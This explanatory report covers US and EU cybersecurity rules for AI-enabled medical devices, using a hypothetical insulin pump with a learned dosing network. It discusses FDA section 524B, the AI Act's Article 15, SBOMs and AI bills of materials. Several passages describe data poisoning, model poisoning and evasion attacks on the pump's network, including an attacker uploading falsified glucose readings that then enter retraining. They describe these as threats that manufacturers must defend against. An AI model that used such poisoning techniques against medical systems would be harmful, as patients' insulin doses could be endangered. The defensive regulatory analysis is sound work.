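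Manufacturers should expect further versions of the FDA's guidance, because Congress told the agency to review it within two years of the 2022 law and periodically after that, in consultation with CISA. A company that began designing a pump in 2022 would have worked under four final versions by now, and a file that cites the June 2025 document is already out of date.

### What happens when a manufacturer falls short

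The first consequence of an incomplete or inaccurate cybersecurity submission is delay. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a transitional policy on refusing submissions for cyber devices expired on 1 October 2023, and the FDA has expected complete files since then. Manufacturers now submit most 510(k)s using an electronic template with a cybersecurity section. If the answers in that section are inaccurate or attachments are missing, the FDA puts the submission on hold at the screening stage.

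The FDA can still reject a complete submission if the device's security is inadequate. In a 510(k), the FDA compares the device with a "predicate", an older product chosen by the company. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a hospital nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The agency may ask for more data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably find the software "not substantially equivalent", which keeps it off the market. For De Novo requests and premarket approvals, the FDA considers security when deciding whether the device is safe and effective.

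The predicate may have lacked the same protection when the FDA cleared it. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *From Vulnerability to Violation* that matching an older device's security may not be enough if the threats have changed. If the example pump's maker chose a predicate with an equation-based controller, it could not rely on that product's tests to show that nobody can tamper with the learned controller's weights or retraining data, because the predicate had neither.

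After sale, the device is enforced against mainly through section 301(q) of the Act, which prohibits failing to meet any requirement of section 524B(b)(2). Violations can lead to injunctions and criminal penalties. Section 524B(b)(2) requires the maker to maintain secure processes and supply patches, so the maker of the example pump would risk a violation by closing its security team a year after launch or leaving a critical flaw unpatched. The vulnerability plan and the SBOM are not among these requirements, so a poor SBOM can delay authorisation but does not violate section 301(q). Separately, if the security instructions are poor, the FDA may treat the device as misbranded for lacking adequate directions for use.

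The False Claims Act is a further risk because it lets the US government recover money from anyone who obtained federal funds through false statements, and lets whistleblowers bring the claim and share the proceeds. Morgan Lewis describes a settlement with Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment. A whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misrepresented them in federal grants and contracts. The case was based on the FDA's older quality rules and did not cite section 524B.

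Morgan Lewis expects the new statute to make such cases easier because companies now make express statements to the government about security. That is plausible, but one settlement over laboratory equipment is weak evidence of how courts would treat an insulin pump. The federal money in a pump case would most likely be Medicare or Medicaid payments, and the government would have to connect the security statements to those payments.

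### Devices authorised before March 2023

Section 524B does not apply to submissions that the FDA received before 29 March 2023, so a pump cleared in 2021 can stay on sale without the SBOM or vulnerability plan that the section requires. But if the manufacturer makes a change that requires FDA review, the new submission has to meet the section in full, even for the unchanged parts of the device.

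Congress specified that section 524B does not reduce the FDA's existing authority to ensure reasonable security, including for devices authorised before the law. The agency used that authority in 2017, more than five years before the law was enacted, when it handled the Abbott pacemaker update as a recall.

Devices with old hardware that cannot accept modern patches are the difficult cases. Morgan Lewis notes that the June 2025 guidance offers no leniency for them. The firm also reads the statute as having no exceptions, which is slightly too strong because section 524B(d) lets the FDA exempt types of device by publishing a list. Without such an exemption, a manufacturer might avoid improving an old product because any improvement that needed review would also require a costly redesign.

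A device with fixed firmware may move from the old rules to the new ones only once in many years. A pump cleared in 2021 would almost certainly come under section 524B when its manufacturer added a learned controller. After that, each retrained version that needed its own submission would also need the section 524B documents, though the FDA asks for less when a change to an algorithm doesn't affect the architecture or connections.

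### The FDA's position on AI

In the general principles of its 2026 guidance, the FDA states that its five security objectives may apply broadly, including to devices containing AI and to cloud services. The guidance contains no separate set of security rules for AI. The five objectives are authenticity (which includes protection against alteration), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update and patch the device securely and in time.

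Most of this applies easily to the example pump. Authenticity means the pump should accept new weights only if it can verify that they came from the manufacturer unaltered. Authenticity also applies to the pump's inputs. The FDA singles out the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump as one where false data could harm a patient. Availability means the pump keeps dosing when the server is down.

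However, the FDA acknowledges, in a passage on data in general, that cryptographic checks can show that nobody altered the data in transit but cannot show that the data are valid. A failing sensor can send a wrong reading that is properly authenticated. With fixed firmware, that reading affects one wearer's doses. If the manufacturer retrains the model on it, the reading can also affect the weights that every wearer receives.

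The FDA has been slower to settle its guidance on AI itself. In January 2025 it issued a draft on AI-enabled device software (FDA, 2025), which covers what to put in a submission and how to manage a model over its life, and names security threats specific to AI. The agency marked the draft as not for implementation. For fiscal 2026 it put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. In April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said staff were still reviewing comments on the draft.

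The final version has since become one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), published on 2 October. The priority list is a goal and does not commit the agency to a date. The FDA appears not to have published the final version by early December 2026, so the maker of the example pump can use the draft as a sign of what reviewers may ask but cannot treat it as settled policy.

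The FDA is addressing generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, separately. On 18 August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to seek views on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the approach as competency-based in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Stakeholders have since offered competing views on the approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Draft guidance on the subject is a priority for fiscal 2027, and Reuter (2026), in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed’s The MedTech Conference*, reported in late October that FDA device leaders had told companies to watch for it. The example pump's network produces only an insulin dose, so this work would not affect it unless the maker gave the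 phone app something like a chatbot to advise wearers on their meals or doses.

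## Establishing what EU law requires of the device

The EU has no counterpart to section 524B. It sets out its main device security duties in a few sentences of the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017), which has applied since May 2021. The AI Act will add duties aimed at learned models from August 2028, unless lawmakers exempt medical devices before then. The Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive cover some of the software and companies around the device.

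### Security in the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the device regulation lists the safety and performance requirements for devices. Three of its provisions deal directly with security:

- Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", taking into account the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation.
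- Section 17.4 requires them to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, that the software needs to run as intended.
- Section 18.8 requires them to protect powered devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the device from working as intended.

The wording of the first two is in CyberCompass' *Medical Device Regulation (MDR) Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices*, a list of the regulation's requirements.

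Section 17.2 is the broadest of the three, and what it requires changes over time. "State of the art" here means generally accepted good practice, so a design that satisfied a notified body in 2021 may not satisfy one in 2027, even if the regulation stays the same. This helps with learned controllers because, although the regulation doesn't mention training data or weights, section 17.2 requires protecting them once good practice does. Proving what good practice is can be difficult. A manufacturer can cite IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for developing health software securely, but no comparable standard yet specifies how to protect a dosing network.

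For the example pump, the list under section 17.4 would include the phone operating systems the app supports, the Bluetooth version and a screen lock. It should also name the glucose sensors. The network was trained on data from particular sensors, with their own delays and errors, and a different sensor model could produce patterns that were not in the training data. The maker would then have to test the network again and perhaps retrain it, whereas an engineer could adapt an equation-based controller by adjusting a term.

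Section 18.8 covers the attacks researchers demonstrated on the Medtronic and Animas pumps, in which an outsider sent commands, but it fits data poisoning less well. Someone could buy an example pump, tamper with the sensor and upload false glucose readings through an ordinary account. If the manufacturer retrained the network on those readings, the attacker would have influenced other people's doses without unauthorised access to any device. The manufacturer would still have to consider this attack under the risk management duty in section 17.2.

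Section 17.1, which is not specifically about security, requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance". A locked network always gives the same dose for the same readings, but one that adapts on the pump might give a different dose a month later. CamAPS FX adapts and is already certified, so repeatability cannot mean identical output forever. The maker of an adapting network would probably have to show that its doses stay within tested limits.

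### The guidance and the notified body's examination

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, wrote guidance on these requirements in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The European Commission publishes it as MDCG 2019-16. The guidance is not legally binding, but *From Principles to Practice*, a paper listed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, calls it the most widely accepted framework of its kind in the EU, so a manufacturer that ignores it will have to explain why.

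The guidance treats security as part of patient safety and covers the device's whole life. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) summarises it as requiring manufacturers to design suitable controls, state the environment in which the device is secure, verify the controls, monitor vulnerabilities after release and tell users enough to keep the device secure. The Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit organisation, highlights two design principles. "Secure by design" means addressing security from the start of development, and "defence in depth" means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the patient.

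Manufacturers also have to reduce risks in a set order. They first remove or reduce a risk through the design, then add protective measures such as encryption, authentication and alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. The maker of the example pump might first design it so that the phone cannot command a dose, then have the pump check the origin of every weights file, and finally tell wearers to pair the pump in private. Relying mainly on such instructions, as Medtronic did for the MiniMed 600 series, may be the best option for a pump already on sale, but a notified body should be reluctant to accept it in a new design.

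The guidance is more than six years old, and its last revision predates the AI Act by four years. It offers the maker of a learned controller little on protecting training data. *A Way Forward for the MDCG 2019-16 Medical Device Security Guidance* (2024), a gap analysis by researchers from EU-funded projects on connected devices, recommends improvements to it.

How closely a notified body examines a device depends on its risk class, which runs from I to III. The regulation puts pacemakers in class III because they are powered implants. It also puts closed-loop systems in class III when their own measurements largely determine the treatment, as the example pump's do. For each class III device, the notified body examines the technical file, including the risk analysis, design, software test results and instructions for use. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it audits the company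 at least once a year after certification.

Under section 17.2, a reviewer of the example pump could therefore already request a penetration test or an analysis of data poisoning. But the EU has dozens of notified bodies and no single agency that gives them detailed guidance on what to request, as the FDA gives its own reviewers, so two of them could reasonably disagree about whether the state of the art includes testing a network against crafted glucose readings. The AI Act would settle much of that disagreement.

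### When a learned controller is high-risk

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system doesn't have to adapt after it goes into use, so a locked neural network counts. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A simple threshold rule or a PID formula would therefore normally fall outside the definition, while predictive controllers with some fitted parameters are harder to classify.

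Most of the Act's technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or is a safety component of such a product. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list.
2. That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

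The example pump clearly meets the second condition. The maker might dispute the first by arguing that the network is a component that automates dosing and has no safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives that argument some support. Its recitals say that systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation have no safety function, and that AI does not acquire one merely by being inside a regulated product.

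The argument would probably fail for an insulin pump. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that AI in a regulated product can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose. A network that sets insulin doses can cause severe hypoglycaemia when it fails. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, also concluded that AI-enabled devices would remain high-risk under the Omnibus deal. The case is even clearer for a network that only suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose, like the safety layer in one of the trials, because its whole purpose is to prevent harm. It would be high-risk even if a conventional formula calculated the doses.

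The main guide to applying the two laws together is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the device authorities issued jointly with the EU's AI Board. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices needing a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but that this does not change their class under the device regulation. A manufacturer can add the AI Act's controls to its existing quality system, technical file and post-sale monitoring if it fully meets both laws. The maker of the example pump therefore needs one assessment and one technical file, which has to be longer to cover both laws.

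The AI Act also lets the notified body see the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If all other reasonable means of checking the system have failed, the notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters. The device regulation has no equivalent provision written for models. A company that buys its model from a supplier should make sure the contract lets it hand over this material.

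### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The manufacturer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

To meet the robustness requirement, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both internal and in its surroundings. Under the article, protective measures could include backup and fail-safe plans. The example pump's dose limiter and the preset delivery rate it uses when a sensor fails are such measures, and a reviewer can check both by conventional methods.

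On cybersecurity, the system must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance. Article 15 then names attacks specific to AI. Manufacturers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning, or tampering with the training data;
- model poisoning, or tampering with ready-made components used in training;
- evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that cause the model to make a mistake;
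- attacks on confidentiality, for example to extract wearers' health data from a model;
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement. A maker that trained its network only on simulated patients, as the University of Virginia did in its first trial, has less reason to worry about false data from wearers, though it would still have to protect the simulator and its output files. The maker of the example pump retrains on wearers' data, so it could not plausibly argue that data poisoning is irrelevant.

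Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the adapting version of the pump gives a wearer slightly too little insulin after dinner. The wearer notices the high reading and injects more with a pen, which the pump does not record. Glucose returns to normal, and the network learns that its small dose was enough. The next evening, it gives the same dose or a smaller one.

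The wording most naturally refers to on-device adaptation. It less clearly covers quarterly retraining, because a locked network does not learn between releases. But the same loop can form when the manufacturer retrains on the logs, and it would then affect every wearer. A careful manufacturer would treat both cases alike, for instance by asking wearers to log pen injections and excluding stretches of data where the fall in glucose does not match the recorded insulin.

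Article 15 mainly adds certainty to what sections 17.2 and 18.8 of the device regulation already require. A competent risk analysis should already find most of these attacks, but under Article 15 the manufacturer cannot leave them out, and the notified body can raise them without first arguing about the state of the art.

### The new dates for the AI Act

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules for products such as medical devices were due to apply on 2 August 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published a package of digital reforms in November 2025, and lawmakers separated the AI part to pass it before the first high-risk deadline in August 2026. The law firm Cooley reported that the resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It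 postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems as reasons.

Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, says the European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements fully into product laws such as the device regulation, which would have given manufacturers a single route to compliance. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed.

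Machinery makers did get that change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead. Makers of industrial robots will find their AI duties in machinery law, while the maker of the example pump has to follow two laws.

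The Omnibus lets the Commission reduce the overlap by limiting particular AI Act duties where a product law provides equivalent protection. That may work for general duties such as keeping a technical file. It would be harder to justify for the AI-specific part of Article 15, because the device regulation does not currently mention data poisoning or evasion.

A manufacturer should start work on Article 15 before 2028. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but a company that retrains every quarter could have trouble showing that no release ever made such a change. A more practical reason to start early is that a network released in late 2028 may learn from readings collected in 2026 and 2027, and a company that kept no record of where those readings came from will struggle to show that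 nobody tampered with them.

### The proposed revision of the device regulation

The device regulation may change before August 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the proposal would take the device regulation out of Section A, so the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a very limited extent. Article 15 would then no longer bind the maker of the example pump directly.

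The proposal would also make cybersecurity an explicit requirement in Annex I, and manufacturers would have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from such checks, but the concern about AI is reasonable. The current law applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

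Keeping the requirements of Article 15 matters more for security than whether one law or two apply to the device. If lawmakers copy the article's content into device law, as they plan to do for machinery, the example pump's maker would have to do the same work under a different law. If they remove it without a replacement, the notified body would have to rely on "state of the art" again. The safest plan for a manufacturer is to prepare evidence on each of the attacks in Article 15, since it would be useful under either outcome.

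### Apps, servers and the companies that run them

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU, but it excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation or the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Manufacturers of covered products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

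The exclusion depends on each product's legal status, so the Cyber Resilience Act may apply to some of a company's products and not others. An app that relays readings and updates for the example pump would almost certainly be part of the device or an accessory to it. The device regulation covers both, so the Act would not apply. But if the company also sold a recipe app with no medical purpose, the Act would apply to that app. The company would have to draw up an SBOM for it, adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The device regulation does not expressly require an SBOM or a disclosure policy for the insulin pump, although a flaw in the pump could kill someone.

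The Act can still help the pump's maker indirectly. It covers the wearer's phone and general-purpose components sold separately, such as a Bluetooth chip. From late 2027, the suppliers of both will have to handle vulnerabilities in a more orderly way.

Servers are harder to classify. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A server that the recipe app needs would therefore be covered along with the app, while a server that supports only the pump would not. If software on the server calculates doses or interprets readings, it is probably a medical device itself. The example pump's retraining server does neither for an individual wearer, and the company does not sell it. But the server produces the weights, which are part of the device, so the notified body has good reason to include it when auditing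 the quality system, as it would include a machine in the factory.

The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) places security duties on organisations. It covers hospitals and other healthcare providers, and it lists the manufacture of medical devices among its "other critical sectors". It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees and to some smaller ones with high turnover. Organisations within its scope must manage risks, including those from suppliers, to the networks and information systems they use, which include any retraining server. They must also have procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities.

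NIS2 works through national laws, so the details vary between countries. Several member states missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting theirs. NIS2 also generally applies where a manufacturer is established, so a US company with no establishment in the EU could sell the example pump in the EU and retrain it on a server in California that NIS2 probably does not cover. The Commission's digital package would amend NIS2 too, but White & Case reported in its account of the Omnibus that those changes were still under negotiation.

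| Part of the example pump's system | Main EU security rules |
|---|---|
| Pump, with its network and dose limiter | Device regulation now; AI Act from August 2028 for the network |
| App that relays readings and updates | Device regulation, as part of the device or an accessory |
| Recipe app with no medical purpose | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Retraining server | Device regulation, through the quality system; NIS2 if the company is within its scope |
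| Wearer's phone | Cyber Resilience Act |

### The EU and US requirements compared

US law is more specific than EU law about the documents and patches a manufacturer must provide, but less specific about attacks on AI. A company selling the example pump in both markets can show the notified body the SBOM and vulnerability plan it prepared for the US as evidence of good practice, even though the device regulation does not require either by name. Evidence prepared for Article 15 would also help the company answer an FDA reviewer who raises data poisoning. The table shows the law as of early December 2026 and leaves out proposals that are not yet law.

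| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Law: section 524B | Absent from the device regulation; law for other digital products from December 2027 |
| Disclosure plan | Law: section 524B requires a plan that includes coordinated disclosure | Guidance: MDCG 2019-16 covers monitoring vulnerabilities and informing users; law in general terms for companies under NIS2 |
| Patch duty | Law: a regular cycle, with faster action on critical flaws | Law in general terms: manufacturers must correct devices that do not conform; a regular patch cycle is absent |
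| AI-specific security | Guidance: a general statement in the FDA's 2026 guidance, and a 2025 draft not yet for implementation | Law, but not yet applicable: Article 15 of the AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |

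## Listing the software, model and data in a bill of materials

A manufacturer can use a standard tool to produce most of the SBOM that section 524B requires. For the example pump, the tool would list the operating system, the Bluetooth software and the library that runs the neural network. It could easily miss the network's weights, and it would not record the data used to train them.

### Matching components to known vulnerabilities

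Suppose the example pump uses version 5.1.3 of a widely used Bluetooth library. The SBOM lists the library's name, supplier and version, and an identifier that a computer can look up in a public database such as the US National Vulnerability Database. The manufacturer runs a tool that checks every component this way each day. If someone reports a flaw in versions 5.0 to 5.2, the tool flags the pump, and an engineer works out whether an attacker could reach the flaw and how an attack could affect the wearer.

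Without such a list, engineers would have to search the code or ask each supplier. The FDA mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in common third-party components that raised safety concerns across a broad range of devices. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), someone who receives an SBOM should also be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. This works only if the list is complete, including the libraries that other libraries depend on.

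A match does not always mean danger, because a pump may contain a flawed function that it never uses. A manufacturer can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, a machine-readable statement of whether a flaw affects a particular product.

### What the FDA asks for

*FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that a 2018 FDA draft would have made companies list hardware as well as software. Industry objected, and the FDA dropped the hardware requirement in 2022. The current guidance recommends a machine-readable SBOM with the baseline attributes from an October 2021 document by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The FDA also asks for support details and an assessment of each known vulnerability. The table shows how the example pump's Bluetooth library might appear.

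| Information | Entry for the Bluetooth library |
|---|---|
| Supplier, name, version and identifier | Invented supplier, library 5.1.3, with its database identifier |
| Relationship to other components | Part of pump firmware 3.2 |
| Author and date of the SBOM | The pump's manufacturer, 1 March 2027 |
| Level of support | Actively maintained |
| End-of-support date | 30 June 2029 |
| Known vulnerabilities | One, found by a database search: a nearby attacker can restart the radio. Dosing continues because the network runs on the pump. |

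The first three rows are baseline attributes. The FDA accepts the support details in a separate document. For each vulnerability, the agency asks how the manufacturer found it, what risk it poses to safety and security, and which controls reduce that risk. Manufacturers should design out any flaw listed in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

The end-of-support date is especially important for implants because a pacemaker may outlast suppliers' support for almost every component in it. The FDA asks manufacturers to plan how they would update or replace components that lose support.

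When a manufacturer changes only the algorithm, such as by retraining it, the FDA asks for less in other areas but still recommends a full software bill of materials (SBOM).

On 29 July 2026 CISA and its partner agencies replaced the US list of minimum elements that NTIA had published in July 2021. The new version adds ten fields, including each component's licence and a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents). It covers every layer of dependencies, whereas the 2021 version covered only the top one. The agencies also ask authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding.

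The new list creates no legal requirements, and the FDA does not appear to have adopted it. The FDA's guidance is five months older and cites NTIA's October 2021 document. The maker of the example pump can therefore follow the 2021 attributes, but it would do better to use the newer list. SBOM tools can fill in most of the new fields automatically, and the hash helps identify a weights file.

### Whether the weights count as software

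The argument for leaving the weights out of the SBOM begins with the statute, which names commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. Weights that a manufacturer trained itself are none of these. The FDA uses the NIST definition, which covers stored data, to explain which products are cyber devices, but does not apply it to the SBOM. Its guidance also describes an update as an action that "modifies device code", and replacing the weights arguably does not do that. CISA's new list lets SBOM authors exclude non-code files. It also defines the hash as one taken from an "executable component artifact", and a weights file does nothing until other software reads it.

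But the statute can also be read to cover the weights file, because its three kinds of component follow the word "including" and so need not be the only ones. The FDA's definition of an SBOM adds custom software and is not limited to the kinds it names. It would also be odd to count the weights file as software when the FDA decides whether the pump is a cyber device but not when the manufacturer lists the pump's software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that CISA took the broader view in 2023, when it wrote that SBOMs should capture AI models and the data they depend on. Even CISA's exception for non-code files allows SBOM authors to include files that matter for security, such as configuration files, and a weights file matters more for security than most of those.

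The case for including the weights is stronger, though the FDA has not settled the question. The manufacturer would need to add only one entry. Without it, the SBOMs for two successive releases could list identical components even though the pumps gave different doses.

Training data is harder to fit into the FDA's wording because it stays on the manufacturer's server and is never installed on the pump. A manufacturer could reasonably leave it out of the SBOM it submits and keep it in a linked record. The case for listing a pre-trained model from an outside supplier is stronger, because the manufacturer starts from the model's weights and they may still affect how the finished controller behaves. If the supplier released the model as open source, it also comes close to the statute's open-source category.

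### What an ordinary SBOM leaves out

SBOM tools look for code and packages, so for a learned controller an ordinary SBOM may omit several things that affect treatment:

- **Weights.** A tool may skip this file because it holds numbers and not code.
- **Training data.** These are the glucose and dosing records from which the network learned.
- **Pre-trained models.** If the manufacturer starts from another organisation's model, it may inherit flaws or deliberate tampering. The downloaded file may also contain malicious code that runs on the training server.
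- **Training code.** The example pump's maker might use a short program to exclude days with unrecorded pen injections. A mistake in that program would change the weights, but the program itself is not in the pump.
- **Labelling suppliers.** The maker might pay a contractor to mark periods when a glucose sensor was failing. If the contractor missed many of them, the network would learn from wrong readings.

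A tester can learn a good deal about conventional firmware by examining the finished program, even though the source code and build tools stay at the company. But a tester who examines the example pump's weights cannot tell which wearers' data the manufacturer used or who labelled it. The manufacturer has to record this information during training, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

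### Formats for models and datasets

The two SBOM formats in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both hold this information. People often call a CycloneDX file that describes models a machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example entry for a text-to-speech model. The entry has the type "machine-learning-model" and names the older model that the developer built on under "pedigree". An attached model card, a structured description of the model, gives the training method, the network type, the inputs and outputs, and a reference to the training data. The format's rules, as reproduced in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, recommend a model card for every component of this type.

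SPDX 3 has one profile, or set of additional fields, for AI software and models (SPDX's *AI*) and another for datasets (SPDX's *Dataset*). The dataset profile covers how someone prepared a dataset, what it contains and how to access it. The SPDX specification requires a licence statement for each model, but ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that the fields for the type of model and its limitations are optional. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from a file that meets the format's rules. Either format would suit the example pump.

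Governments have begun to recommend what these files should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out the idea in June 2025 in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's agency hosts. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May with a list of minimum elements for AI, to be used in addition to those for ordinary software. It groups them under seven headings, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security. For each model, it recommends recording:

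- the version, date and producer;
- the model's known limitations and any earlier model it came from;
- the training method, including any continual learning;
- a hash, with the weights file given as an example of what to hash.

The G7 entry for datasets includes a hash, the source of the data, and the steps used to collect, process and label it. Another element links to information on known vulnerabilities in the model.

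The G7 list is voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops. CISA's July list refers readers to the G7 list but adds no AI fields of its own. The FDA's February guidance predates the G7 list, so a manufacturer that follows the list is going beyond what the FDA recommends. But the dataset records would help the manufacturer show a notified body how it protects against data poisoning.

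### How complete AI bills of materials are

Public models rarely come with enough information to fill in these fields. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study used an open-source tool to build a CycloneDX file from each model's public page and score the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and no file scored above 69.

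| Information | Share of files that contained it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

The last row shows why a reviewer should read the entries as well as count them. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A tool that checked only for empty descriptions would have passed almost all the files.

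The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 files. At least some developers had very likely written about these topics, so the tool may have failed to extract the information. About 84% of the models also generate text, unlike a dosing network. The study is most relevant to manufacturers that download pre-trained models. They will often have to ask the developer what data a model was trained on.

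A manufacturer that trains its own model can do much better by creating the record during training. Erfan and colleagues describe a system, AIBoMGen, that automatically captures the datasets, computing environment and hashes, then signs the result. For a company that retrains every quarter, this is more reliable than asking an engineer to fill in a form afterwards.

### The example pump's entries

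In this example, the pump's maker downloaded glucose-base 1.0, a small open-source network for predicting glucose. Each quarter, the maker trains a fresh copy of this parent model on the latest quarter's data from wearers. The table shows the main entries for two releases, with invented names and shortened hashes.

| Entry | Release of 1 March 2027 | Release of 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime library, which runs the network | SmallNet Runtime 2.4.1 | Unchanged |
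| Weights file, version | 2027.1 | 2027.2 |
| Weights file, hash | 3fa9…c210 | b71e…08d4 |
| Training set, version | Wearer data, October–December 2026 | Wearer data, January–March 2027 |
| Training set, hash | 60c2…9a17 | e845…13fb |
| Training set, labelling | Contractor A marked sensor faults | Unchanged |
| Parent model | glucose-base 1.0, hash 77d0…4e5b | Unchanged |

The maker issues a new SBOM with each release, as CISA's list recommends. The runtime library's entry hasn't changed since the March SBOM, but the maker has to check it again because someone may have reported a flaw in version 2.4.1 since then. The maker also has to keep the March SBOM for as long as any pump runs that release. With four releases a year and some wearers slow to update, several versions will be in use at once, and the FDA recommends assessing each vulnerability for every version in use.

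These records are most useful when something goes wrong with the data. Suppose contractor A reports in August that an employee deliberately mislabelled sensor faults in the October–December data. The maker can find from its records that release 2027.1 used that training set and 2027.2 did not. It then needs to know which pumps still run 2027.1, so it should also record the release installed on each pump.

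The answer would be different if the maker started each retraining from the previous release, which may save computing time. The parent of 2027.2 would then be 2027.1, so the mislabelled data could have influenced both releases and every later one. The maker would have to follow the chain of parents to find all the affected versions. Starting from the same parent each quarter makes such a problem easier to contain, although a flaw in glucose-base 1.0 could still affect every release.

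### What the list cannot show about a learned controller

Public vulnerability databases cover products that outsiders can name and examine. The example pump's weights are private, so a search for them will return no matches however badly the network behaves. An automated report might present this as a clean result, just like the meaningful one for the Bluetooth library. The manufacturer should mark the weights as outside the scope of the search and include its own list of known problems with each release. The G7 element on vulnerabilities allows for this, since it can link to a list that the model's provider maintains. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and must be connected to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

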